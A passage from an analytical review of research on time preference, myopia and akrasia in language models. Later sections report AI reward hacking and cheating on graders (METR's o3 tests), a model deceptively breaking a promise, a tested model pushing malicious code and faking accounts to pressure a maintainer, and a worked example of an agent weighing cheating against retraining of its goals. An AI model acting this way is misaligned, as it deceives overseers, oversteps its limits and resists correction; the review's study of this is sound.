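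| Model | Implied annual rate | Reliability | Sum in five years worth $100 now at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 0.80 | $177 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 0.95 | $130 |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 0.87 | $140 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 0.98 | $128 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.4% | 0.75 | $145 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4% | 0.95 | $131 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 0.84 | $176 |

Newer models mostly accepted a smaller premium for waiting, and their choices were more consistent. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the clear exception, and it was especially impatient about one-month delays. Fish and colleagues note that this impatience would make sense if the model was accounting for the trouble of arranging a later payment. At 5 percent annual interest, waiting a month for $100 earns the user only about 40 cents, which may not be worth the trouble.

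These rates are close to what a saver or borrower might get in real life, so the models may simply be estimating a market rate. A fall from 11 to 5 percent could then mean a better estimate rather than more patience. When the prompt gave the user's preferred interest rate, the 15 models that took this test chose accordingly at least 94 percent of the time, so the rate a model uses without instructions is only a default. Adding one of 36 names for the user barely changed that default rate.

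Instructions about the future have more influence. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh et al., 2025) compared models' choices under prompts that encouraged focusing on the present or the future. DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, two models that reason before answering, chose the later options when the prompt was future-oriented, but only partly adapted their choices to the user's identity or location. The models that followed the time instructions correctly also leaned towards the future when deciding for themselves as AIs, so the role of "AI" may itself encourage some patience.

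### A hyperbola without a broken plan

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had models choose between $1,000 now and $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that a model valued as much as $1,000 now, then fitted an exponential and a hyperbolic curve to the results. GPT-4o's choices followed the hyperbola closely and the exponential poorly. The researchers excluded models whose answers gave no consistent curve. Among the rest, the hyperbolic fit improved with model size, while the exponential fit worsened. Less noisy answers alone should have improved both fits, so the shape of the curve seems to change with scale.

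The experiment can't show whether larger models are more prone to reverse their plans, as hyperbolic discounters do, because every question included an immediate payment.

Suppose models A and B both require simple interest of 2 percent a month to wait. After n months, each requires 1 + 0.02n times the original sum, which is exactly the hyperbolic formula. The two models would give the same answers to all of Mazeika and colleagues' questions.

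The next choice is between $1,000 in 59 months and $1,015 in 60. Model A discounts both payments back to today, gets about $459 and $461, and chooses the $1,015. Model B considers only the extra month and would need $1,020 to wait that long, so it chooses the $1,000. After 59 months, both take the $1,000, which reverses model A's plan but follows model B's.

To tell them apart, a researcher would have to ask about the distant pair, then ask again with only the date changed. Halevy had to wait four or five weeks to do this with his students, whose circumstances may have changed. With a language model, it takes seconds and everything else can stay the same. But a plan made in one conversation doesn't carry over to a separate one. To find out whether a model abandons its plan, the researcher would have to leave its earlier decision in the conversation, and the model might then stick to that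 decision just to be consistent with the text.

Mazeika and colleagues interpret the hyperbolic shape as a sign that larger models give considerable weight to the future, but the shape alone doesn't show this. Although a hyperbola flattens at long delays, the weight that remains depends on k, the strength of impatience, so two models can both fit a hyperbola perfectly even if one is ten times as impatient as the other.

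### Lower discount rates than people's

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) estimated the discount rate k with a 27-question form that psychologists use with people. The models were three to eight times more patient than people, with values all below 0.005 per day compared with about 0.013. At the human rate, $100 now is worth as much as $230 in a hundred days. At the models' rates, it is worth as much as about $116 to $143.

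Yet the rates in *EconEvals* imply only $101 to $103 for the same delay. The two studies tested different models, so question wording may not explain the whole difference. Still, a model that looks patient compared with a person answering the same questionnaire can look very impatient compared with a model choosing for a user with a bank account. A single discount rate for a model means little without the question used to measure it.

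Rios-Sialer and colleagues also let models write out their reasoning before answering. This made a model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) more impatient and one with 8 billion more patient. Only the larger model's change matched that of people, who chose more patiently when they had an hour to think before dividing up their work. Two models are too few to show that the effect depends on size, but they do show that written reasoning can make a model either more or less patient.

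In their other test, they presented 960 investment choices between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years. Some prompts set a deadline of between one and five years, which made the smaller sum the correct answer because only it would arrive in time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the small model they studied most closely, still chose the ten-year option about half the time. Its choice depended mainly on the order of the options, and the size of the larger reward made almost no difference.

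The model makes the opposite error from myopia when it picks a distant reward that will arrive too late to be of use. Qwen3-4B made this planning error even though it had stable preferences. When the prompt gave no deadline, swapping the options did not change which one it preferred.

Of the 30 models tested, only frontier ones respected the deadline in 95 to 100 percent of cases. They included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude models. The smaller Claude models did so using a simple either-or rule that stopped working at longer horizons. A high score shows that a model can work out which rewards will arrive in time, but not how much it would give up for a reward that takes longer.

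### Changing the preference from inside

In the same study, Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked for the parts of Qwen3-4B that produce its choices between near and distant rewards. They copied pieces of its internal activity from one prompt into another and checked whether the choice changed. The largest effects came from the middle and upper layers, especially layer 24's attention component, which passes information between different parts of the text. Time horizons from seconds to centuries formed an ordered series of clusters in the network's activity. Where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, this series collapsed into a simple preference for the short or the long term.

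They then tried steering the model by adding a fixed pattern to its activations as it ran. The pattern came from a probe that distinguished short-term from long-term content. At the best setting, in layer 22, adding it multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4. If the two answers were the only possibilities, the chance of the long-term one would rise from roughly 54 to 80 percent. Subtracting the pattern shifted answers towards the short term. In free writing, the model described a problem as an emergency to triage when steered towards the short term, and as a matter of strategy when steered towards the long term. The text got worse when they made the pattern about a fifth stronger than the best setting.

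The probe read the time horizon best in layer 26, with 99.2 percent accuracy, but steering worked less well there than in layers 19 to 22. A network can therefore represent a time horizon very clearly in a layer where changing it has only a modest effect on behaviour. For the same reason, Taufeeque and colleagues edited their Sokoban agent's plan after learning to read it.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe the steering evidence as suggestive. It comes from one small model, and the pattern may change how much the model talks about the long term more than it changes how the model values delay. A stronger test would be to steer the model and then remeasure its whole discount curve. If the pattern acts on patience itself, the steered model should discount each month of waiting less.

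### Twenty minutes with a marshmallow

In the Stanford marshmallow experiments, children could eat one treat right away or wait and get a better reward. Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026), in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, turned this into a text game and ran it 19,200 times with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. Each minute, the prompt gives the elapsed time, and the model has to wait or eat the marshmallow. Eating scores 1 point and ends the game, while waiting for all twenty minutes scores 2.

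The researchers varied four main conditions. Only some agents could see what others in their group were doing. Some had to question themselves before each decision, while for others this was optional. Most also had a persona that gave them an age (child, adult or senior) and a liking for sweets that ranged from neutral to craving.

Overall, 24.1 percent of the agents ate the marshmallow. About half of these ate it at the first decision, as an agent that discounts steeply might. For an agent with a constant discount factor, waiting twenty minutes for twice the reward is worthwhile only if the factor is above about 0.966 per minute.

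The other half are harder to explain, because they started to wait and then gave up. The reward for waiting gets closer every minute, so its discounted value rises, while the marshmallow on the table is always worth 1. An agent that thinks waiting is worthwhile at the start should think so even more strongly ten minutes later. This is true of exponential, hyperbolic and β–δ discounters. Something else must vary during the wait, such as the agent's patience, as in Chatterjee and Garrett's model, or the behaviour of the others in its group. Plain inconsistency could also be enough. If every waiting agent had about a 0.75 percent chance of eating in any given minute, regardless of its reasons, the number that later gave up would be close to the number observed.

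Manakina and colleagues had predicted that more structured prompts would make the agents wait longer, but compulsory self-questioning made them more likely to eat the marshmallow. For an agent that was still waiting, it multiplied the odds of eating in a given minute by 1.42 (95 percent confidence interval 1.35 to 1.50). Over the whole game, 25.8 percent of the agents that had to question themselves ate the marshmallow, compared with 22.3 percent of those that could choose whether to do so.

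Roughly two thirds of this difference arose at the first decision. Manakina and colleagues suggest that the questions may draw attention to the temptation when it matters most. The agents are reflecting on themselves, but reflection only helps if it brings up a reason to wait, and asking themselves how much they want the marshmallow may just remind them that they want it.

### Impatience supplied by the prompt

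The personas had far larger effects than the questioning. Describing the agent as a child rather than an adult multiplied the odds of eating in a given minute by 66, so a risk of 0.1 percent would become about 6 percent. For a senior, the odds were 7.5 times the adult's. An agent with a neutral attitude to sweets had 3 percent of the odds of one that craved them. Without an assigned age or craving, nearly every agent waited to the end. Even then, compulsory questioning did slightly worse than optional questioning, so the personas don't fully explain the difference.

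In this experiment, most of the impatience came from a self-description that the researchers supplied. The persona works as a self-concept, since it defines who the agent is and what it wants, and the agents referred to it in their reasoning. The payday borrowers' accurate forecasts failed to correct their behaviour. An agent that describes itself as a child who craves sweets, and predicts that it will eat the marshmallow, also has an accurate self-model, but its self-description causes it to eat.

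It's doubtful whether this counts as myopia. A model told to be a child with a craving may be following its instructions well, like an actor playing an impatient character. If its goal is to play the part, eating the marshmallow achieves that goal and gives up nothing it wanted. Scoring 1 instead of 2 doesn't show that the model acted against its interests, because it gets nothing outside the game for the extra point. A persona would be more worrying if it also changed how the model did real work, for example if a coding agent told it was impatient stopped running its tests.

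The results also came from one small model with a single set of sampling settings. The same researchers partly addressed this in a follow-up, *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026), in which they ran the game 84,540 times with eight models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-3.1. About one run in six ended early. In the original study, agents that could see their peers were somewhat more likely to give in, but across the eight models, seeing peers made almost no difference. None of the eight is close to the strongest models of late 2026.

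The follow-up also classified the reasons that agents wrote just before they ate. Craving accounted for 37 percent and weighing costs and benefits for 34 percent. The reasons closely fitted the personas, with agents playing children writing mostly about craving and those playing seniors mostly about costs and benefits. Among agents that gave up in the last few minutes, a fifth blamed tiredness or boredom, although they had not really waited fifteen minutes. Bogdanov and colleagues treat these texts as behaviour to study and not as evidence of what caused the choice, which seems right.

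Bogdanov and colleagues also looked for texts that argued for both waiting and eating. Someone who writes that she should wait, but that she will eat the marshmallow anyway, sounds like Bratman's Sam with his wine. Only about 1 percent of the texts contained such contradictions. The share rose with the number of words such as "because", "if" and "but" in the reasoning, from 0.4 percent in the quarter with the fewest to 1.9 percent in the quarter with the most. They take this as a warning against assuming that more reasoning makes an agent more consistent.

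The link is very weak, however, with a correlation of 0.04. Part of it may also come from the measurement, since a sentence like "I should wait, but I'll eat" counts both as a contradiction and, because of the "but", as denser reasoning. The more important result for akrasia may be that nearly all the agents that gave in offered a reason for eating without also arguing for waiting.

### What models prefer when they play

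A model may not act on the preferences it states. Mazeika and colleagues tested this by asking models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option they had ranked highest in earlier comparisons a little over 60 percent of the time, and smaller models did so less often.

A game is a harder test because a move can have consequences several rounds later. In the Preference–Behavior Model, which Abels and colleagues published in October 2026, δ is the player's discount factor when it plans to the end of the game, and ω is the probability that it looks only one step ahead on a given move. The probability of an action is then

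(1 − ω) × p(full plan) + ω × p(one step),

where each p is the probability of the action under that way of planning. The complete model also allows for imprecise choices, a habit of repeating the last move and occasional random lapses.

A researcher can tell δ and ω apart by increasing a move's later gains, which can change the behaviour of an impatient player but not of one that sometimes fails to look ahead. Suppose a player loses 3 points now by making a move and gains 2 in each of the next two rounds. A player with δ = 0.6 values the move at −3 + 1.2 + 0.72 = −1.08 and refuses. A player with δ = 1 and ω = 0.4 values it at +1 when it plans ahead, so it accepts 60 percent of the time. If the later gains double to 4 each, the first player values the move at +0.84 and always accepts. The second still accepts only 60 percent of the time, because otherwise it doesn't consider the later gains.

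Abels and colleagues fitted this model to Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in three games about shared resources. It predicted new choices better than a version that assumed perfect planning and almost perfectly precise choices. But that version removed discounting, one-step planning and the other imperfections together, so the comparison doesn't show how much discounting contributed. Abels and colleagues also caution that fitting preferences and planning jointly may not separate them in a unique way.

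Abels and colleagues compared how the models played three games with their answers to 15 questionnaire-style tests of how much they cared about other people's payoffs and the environment. None of these tests measured patience. The models were more generous in the tests than in the games, possibly because they were too short-sighted in the games to see how generosity would pay off. But this can't be the whole explanation, because even in the final round, when there was no future left to discount or plan for, the models kept more for themselves in all three games than expected from their answers.

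Agents didn't always follow their instructions in games either. Abels and colleagues told some agents to care only about the environment, which should give the environment a weight of 1. Its estimated weight was 0.95 in the questionnaires and 0.99 in a game about avoiding a shared loss, but only 0.42 in a game where players drew on a shared resource.

A model's behaviour in one game was a better guide to its behaviour in another. Abels and colleagues could usually predict a model's choices in one game from its play in a different game alone, at least as accurately as by assuming that it followed its instructions perfectly. If patience works the same way, which these experiments did not test, a developer who wants to know how a model will handle a long task would learn more from watching it do another long task than from asking whether it would like $100 now.

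## Language models that act against their own stated judgement

Some researchers ask a language model about an action and also observe whether the model takes it. They often find a knowing–doing gap, a measured difference between the action a model says or represents as best and the one it takes. This gap doesn't establish akrasia, because the model's answer might reflect somebody else's standard, or its judgement might have been different when it acted. Much of the evidence consists of the model's own words, so a first step is to find out how accurately a model can describe itself.

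### How well models can report on themselves

In Lindsey's experiments, Claude Opus 4.1 named a concept injected into its activations about a fifth of the time under the best settings. To get the activation pattern for "dust", for example, Lindsey recorded the model's activations just before it answered a request to talk about dust, then subtracted the average activations for other words. Lindsey told the model in a prompt that researchers might inject thoughts into it, and counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept.

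In 100 trials with no planted concept, the model never claimed to notice a thought, so lucky guesses can't explain the successes. Planting a concept also didn't make it answer yes more often to unrelated questions.

In most trials, though, the model failed to report the planted concept, which sometimes affected its words anyway. With "ocean" planted, it once denied detecting any thought and added that the ocean remained calm. It did much worse without a hint, and when Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept.

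Another experiment tested whether a model can tell which words it intended to say. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply, and the model afterwards called it an accident. When Lindsey also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's earlier activations, the model described the word as intentional. The model therefore seems to use its earlier activations to judge whether an output was its own. Its denial that it intended a word can carry some information, but an experimenter can make it claim a word it did not generate.

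Lindsey stresses that these abilities are unreliable and that a model may invent the details it adds to a correct report. A single planted concept, such as "dust", is also much simpler than the reasons for an action, so a model that can sometimes name one may still be unable to say why it took a shortcut.

### Knowing the best move and not making it

Researchers can rely less on self-reports if they give a model a task where they can calculate the best action. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) used a game with several buttons, each with payouts that vary around a different average. The player has 50 presses to earn as much as possible, so it has to decide when to stay with the best button so far and when to try others.

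A well-known algorithm for such games, called UCB, tries every button once and then always chooses the one with the highest score. A button's score is its average reward so far plus a bonus that is larger for buttons the player has seldom tried. In the usual version, the bonus after t presses in total is √(2 ln t / n) for a button pressed n times. Suppose one of two buttons has averaged 0.5 over ten presses and the other 0.3 over two. Their scores are about 1.20 and 1.88, so the algorithm chooses the second, even though its average reward is lower.

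Schmied and colleagues had Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model write out this algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. The model identified the right button in its calculations 87 percent of the time. But even when its reasoning was correct, it usually acted greedily, choosing the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried. In the paper's detailed results, 58 percent of the actions that followed correct reasoning were greedy and only 21 percent were the best available, though the introduction gives the greedy share as 64 percent.

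By these definitions, the greedy button can differ from the best one only if the model has never pressed the best one, so every greedy mistake is a failure to try a new button. These mistakes are myopic in the sense used here, because the first press of a new button risks a little reward now for information that could improve every later press.

It is less clear that the model acted against its own judgement. The prompt told it to follow the algorithm, and it may have calculated the scores without concluding that the button with the highest score was the best one to press. Or it may have lost track between the calculation and the answer, which would be a planning error. The problem seems to be specific to exploration. When the models had to try every button at the start, Gemma 2 27B came close to the algorithm's results.

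Schmied and colleagues also trained the two smaller Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on the rewards they earned in the game. Both models lost less reward afterwards. Adding a bonus for untried buttons during training raised the share of buttons tried from about 50 to 70 percent. Schmied and colleagues conclude that training narrowed the knowing–doing gap, but most of their evidence is indirect, because they measured the gap on the largest model and trained the other two.

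### Reading beliefs and values from inside

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the beliefs and values behind each move a language model made in a small maze drawn in text. The model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The researchers used probes on its activations to estimate its beliefs about where it was and whether it had the key. They then looked for the values that best explained its moves, assuming it preferred moves that led to more valuable states.

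For each move a, they calculated a belief–action gap

R = maxₐ′ E[V(a′)] − E[V(a)],

where V is the inferred value of the state that a move leads to, and E averages over the states the model might be in, according to the probes. Suppose the probes put the model on one square with probability 0.8 and on another with probability 0.2. Moving up is worth 2 from the first square and nothing from the second, while moving left is worth 1 from either. Up is then worth 1.6 on average, so a model that moves left has a gap of 0.6.

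Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to answer immediately and 0.268 when it could reason first. The improvement didn't come from the model having a better idea of its location, because the probes identified its exact location 35 percent of the time before it reasoned and only 13 percent afterward.

A vaguer belief can also shrink R by itself, because averaging over many squares brings the expected values of the four moves closer together. Okcu and colleagues also report a measure that avoids this problem by comparing the chosen move with the best move from each possible square. This second measure fell much less, from 0.681 to 0.582.

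The inferred values are another weak point. Okcu and colleagues' value model correctly predicted 29 percent of held-out moves before reasoning and 45 percent after it, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Because it mispredicts most moves, a large gap may only show that it has the language model's values wrong. Inferring values from choices also hides consistent akrasia, since someone who took a second helping every night while thinking it a mistake would appear to value second helpings.

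In three simpler examples, the model was asked directly and correctly reported that a wall blocked one direction, then chose that direction anyway. However, the report and the move came from separate runs, so the model's input did not include its answer about the wall when it chose the move.

Okcu and colleagues also found that what the model writes as it reasons can change what it does. They added a sentence to its reasoning saying that its second choice of move was correct. The model switched to that move every time when it had given its first choice a probability below 0.7, and still switched in 62.5 percent of cases when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed its choice less than 10 percent of the time.

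Yet the model typically settled on a move about halfway through its reasoning, and almost always before it stated one. Its later text may therefore be commentary on a choice it has already made. A statement in that text that another move would be better is still relevant to akrasia, but a researcher can't assume that the judgement came before the choice.

More reasoning doesn't always make a model's advice fit its stated values better. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, asked models which of ten values, such as security or achievement, they would encourage in someone with a given dilemma, then compared the answers with the advice the models gave. Reasoning step by step lowered the match in GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, but raised it in Gemini 3 Flash from 0.477 to 0.498, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and random answers score about 0.3.

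This measure penalises short replies. If a model says it would encourage kindness but its advice doesn't address kindness, the advice is scored as neutral and counted as a mismatch. Leaving a value out of advice is also a much smaller failure than acting against it. The result is a reason not to generalise from the maze, where reasoning helped a model act on information about walls and doors.

### When the question changes as well

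In *The Seeds of Scheming*, Yang (2025) introduces the Akrasia Benchmark to measure akrasia in language models directly. It has 132 questions with settled answers, such as what the capital of France is. A model first answers each question in its plain form. It then gets the same question in other words, after about 250 tokens of filler text, and with a temptation to answer wrongly. The temptation might be a decoy option or a remark that many people say the capital is London. Yang counts a correct first answer followed by a wrong one as an akratic slip.

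Rewording and filler had almost no effect. Under temptation, Llama 3.1 8B kept 83 to 88 percent of its correct answers, depending on how Yang sampled its replies. GPT-4o-mini kept 94 to 96 percent, and Qwen2.5 7B kept 96 to 97 percent.

A model that answers "London" after reading in the tempting prompt that many people say so may have changed its judgement and now judge that London is correct. Its answer would then match its current judgement, so it would be no more akratic than the salesperson who had changed her mind by March. The model also has nothing to gain by saying London. To distinguish akrasia from a changed judgement, Yang would have to ask for the model's judgement inside the tempting prompt and then see whether the model acts on it. Yang calls the method preliminary and too simple to catch subtler lapses.

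Yang also asked 11 models whether scheming (pretending to share their developers' aims while secretly pursuing others) was the best course of action. All rejected it, although in earlier tests several had behaved in ways that looked like scheming. Their rejection of scheming in general does not show whether they recognised the particular case as scheming when they acted.

*Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 models ordinary office software tools and clearly unethical workplace requests, such as filtering out female job applicants. The models made substantive tool calls in nearly 17,000 of about 194,000 sessions. In 8.57 percent of those 17,000, the model refused or objected in words but carried out the harmful request in the same session. These roughly 1,440 cases make up 0.7 percent of all sessions.

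Some of these cases are probably misclassified. Another language model sorted them, and when a human checked a small sample, only two thirds of its labels of this kind were right. A case is akrasia only if the model objected before making the tool call and made it anyway. But the sorting model read the final message together with the tool calls, and an objection in the final message can come after the harm, which may make it closer to regret.

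Standards set from outside did influence the models. When a system prompt told them to weigh ethics and refuse harmful requests, they took harmful actions in 2.76 percent of sessions, compared with 13.64 percent without those instructions.

### Cheating and attacks that models call wrong

METR's 2025 tests of o3 remain the best-known case of a model condemning its own plan. In all ten checks, o3 disowned its plan to copy the scoring program's answer. On some other tasks where it had exploited the scoring, it reliably said that its actions fitted the user's intention, so it was not just automatically answering "no" to a suspicious question. The tests are now dated, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since found that every model in one of its analyses tried to cheat some of the time.

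METR also changed the instructions, but telling o3 not to cheat, or to solve the task in the intended way, made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most of 20 attempts. When the prompt described the work as helping scientists, with real consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 out of 20. METR admits that this scenario was contrived enough for o3 to see through it. People paid to take METR's tests had a similar incentive to cheat, and METR knows of only one who did so in a comparable way, though they had easier methods, such as starting the clock late.

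A more serious case followed in July 2026, when AISI was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by having it retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In the worst run, according to AISI (2026), the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm followed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic applies to its general releases were off.

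At first AISI could not tell when Mythos 5 understood that its actions were real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) reports on simulated replays of the test. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. During the task, it often used invalid justifications to conclude that its targets were part of the simulation. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

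A short planning horizon can't explain this attack. Inventing several people and having them lobby a stranger takes many steps, none of which immediately gets the model its data. Mythos 5 pursued the task patiently but disregarded the limits on it.

Whether the model acted akratically depends on what it believed during the attack. If it was convinced that the maintainer was simulated, it acted in line with a judgement that was false and badly supported. It would then be closer to McIntyre's person who rationalises giving in than to one who knowingly breaks a resolution. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications make models harder to monitor, and they advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

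### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model might take an action it recognises as wrong because it predicts that the action will score well. Reward-seeking means choosing actions based on what the model believes will be rewarded by the grader, the process that scores its output. When the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that tries to follow the developers' intentions, which makes reward-seeking hard to detect.

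Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believe. OpenAI and the safety laboratory Apollo Research carried out the study. The researchers trained each model on thousands of invented articles, memos and training manuals describing a world in which the grader has a particular preference. They did this rather than state the preference in the prompt because a capable model might have disbelieved the prompt or recognised a test. The documents describe what graders and others want but are written to avoid showing AI systems acting on it, so the model has no behaviour to copy.

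One such belief is not enough. A model that learns that graders like a certain coding style may infer that users like it too, and adopt it to please them. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of each model. The first learned that the grader wants a behaviour and that another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite. The second learned the reverse. If R₁ and R₂ are the rates at which the two copies show the behaviour, the pull of the grader is

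Δ = ln[R₁/(1 − R₁)] − ln[R₂/(1 − R₂)].

A positive value means the model sides with the grader. Using log-odds lets the researchers compare initially common behaviours with rare ones.

To check the method, they applied it to three models they had trained to please the grader, the user and OpenAI's leadership respectively. It usually identified whom each model had been trained to please. The exception was the model trained to please the user, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four kinds of task, probably because the original model already did.

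They then studied snapshots from the reinforcement learning that produced o3's capabilities, taken from a run without safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool, then finds that it can't complete its coding task without that tool.

| Snapshot | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Odds multiplied by |
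|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late snapshot broke its promise about as often before it read any of the documents as it did at 87 percent. The documents about task completion therefore didn't make an honest model dishonest. The belief that graders reward honesty almost stopped the lying, even though the same documents said that OpenAI's leadership cared only about finishing the task.

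Results were similar in a second test, where the model could falsify a report to avoid bad consequences, and for trivial choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 kinds of coding task, the grader's influence on the model grew during training, while the model's choices in conflicts between users, OpenAI's leadership and European law changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on some tasks and doubtful on others. Højmark and colleagues checked whether later snapshots were just better at absorbing the documents or reasoned for longer, and found that neither explained the change.

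Learning to exploit scoring flaws seems to strengthen the tendency. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to cheat on tests. On one point of coding style, it shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

These snapshots are not the o3 that METR tested or that OpenAI released, so the 87 percent figure doesn't estimate how often the released model lied. The method can also fail if a model doesn't recall the documents during a task. But it measures a causal effect of the model's beliefs, which asking the model about its motives can't do.

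### Four explanations for the gap

The same words and the same act can have different causes, and each cause predicts something different.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Akrasia | The model judges the action worse overall while taking it, and that judgement influences its other choices | Objections alongside harmful tool calls (Bonás and colleagues), if they come before the act |
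| Separate contexts | The judgement changes when the researcher asks inside the task | Mythos 5's belief in a simulation; changed answers under temptation (Yang) |
| Learned habit | The action continues where it no longer pays | A search for stored answers that didn't exist (METR) |
| Reward-seeking | The action changes with beliefs about the grader | Promise-breaking at 87 or 9 percent (Højmark and colleagues) |

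Separate contexts are a bigger problem for models than for people. A person who says on Monday that an act is wrong still has some memory of saying so when tempted on Tuesday. When a researcher questions a model in a separate conversation, nothing it says there reaches the conversation in which it acts. The model may have the same general knowledge in both, but it has to form the judgement again during the task, where a long list of instructions and a goal also influence it. This explanation fits Mythos 5 well but o3 less well, since METR put its question right after the plan.

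Models can keep habits from training that no longer help them. On one programming task, METR often saw agents write code to read the contest answers, although the task supplied none. METR counted this as reward hacking because the agents could have learned it by being rewarded for such searches earlier. In the button game, the smallest Gemma 2 model kept pressing whichever button appeared most often in its history, even when that button gave low rewards. Schmied and colleagues suspect that it learned this by imitating text. The largest model had mostly lost this habit but was still greedy, so the habit and the greediness probably have different causes.

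Højmark and colleagues' experiment resembles the devaluation test, in which an over-trained rat keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. After the late snapshot learned that graders reward honesty, it mostly stopped breaking its promise, even though it had no new experience of losing reward for breaking it. A habit would have continued. The comparison isn't exact, since the snapshot learned through further training, but its promise-breaking looks much more like planning for a reward than like habit.

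For this reason, even a model that condemns its plan and then carries it out need not be akratic. In one transcript, which Højmark and colleagues picked as an illustration, the late snapshot recalled that OpenAI's leadership regards a broken commitment as a failure. It then decided that the grader wouldn't pass an honest admission that the task was unfinished and beyond it, described its plan as "explicit deception" and went ahead. If it wanted the grader's approval above all, it did what it judged best, and it used "deception" to describe the act accurately without telling itself to avoid it, as in Hare's "inverted-commas" use of "ought".

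Reward-seeking and habit can coexist in one model, since Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a tendency that a model may show on coding tasks but not in ordinary chat. Akrasia is also possible but has the weakest support. None of these experiments found a model that followed a judgement in one situation, even though this lowered its score, and then acted against that judgement in another while still holding it and being able to act otherwise.

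### What a cheat gains and loses

If a model raises its score by cheating, in breach of a value it has stated, developers who notice may retrain it. Retraining matters to the model only if one of its goals is to keep its present goals.

Suppose an honest attempt earns a reward of 0.6 and a cheat earns 1, with a 20 percent chance that the developers later discover the cheat and retrain the agent. One agent cares only about its reward in the current episode, the single run of the task being scored, so it cheats. A second agent also wants to keep its current goals, which it values at 5 on the same scale. For this agent, cheating is worth 1 − 0.2 × 5 = 0, so it works honestly. If the chance of discovery were below 8 percent, it would cheat too.

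The first agent makes no mistake by its own standards. It gives up nothing it wants, because its goals give no weight to what happens after the episode. It may plan well within the episode, so it isn't impatient like an agent with a low γ. It could still cheat even if it predicted its own retraining exactly and could explain why the developers would object.

If the second agent cheated because it overlooked the risk of discovery, it was acting against its own interests, and a better self-model could help it without necessarily making it honest. Højmark and colleagues distinguish models that want the grader's approval for its own sake from models that seek it to protect some other aim, such as avoiding modification. Both kinds follow the grader while it is watching, so their measurement can't distinguish them. But the second kind has no reason to follow the grader once the grader can no longer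 affect that other aim.

Retraining may not remove reward-seeking from either agent. When developers penalise a cheat, they might change the model's goals or only teach it that graders now check for that cheat. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeker that correctly anticipates the new grader will score as well as an honest model, so training would not correct it.

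## Whether greater capability removes myopic behaviour

Retraining may fail to correct a reward-seeker, but its short-sighted behaviour might still disappear as developers make their models more capable. The agents in Gabaix and Laibson's model, Jiang and colleagues' tests and the Sokoban puzzle already wanted the larger, later reward. They lacked only enough computing capacity, data or thinking time to plan for it.

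### Repairing one's own preferences

In his 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that an AI system able to improve itself will look for inconsistencies in its own preferences and remove them, because they waste resources it could use for its goals.

Present bias is an inconsistency of this kind, and a trader could profit from it. Suppose an agent with β = 0.7 and δ = 1 is due to receive 100 on day 30. On day 0, she values this at 70 and a payment of 120 on day 31 at 84, so she will pay up to 14 to swap the 100 for the 120. On day 30, the 120 is still worth only 84 to her, but the 100 would be immediate and so worth the full 100. She will therefore pay up to 16 to swap back. The agent then has the same 100 she started with, and the trader has made almost 30.

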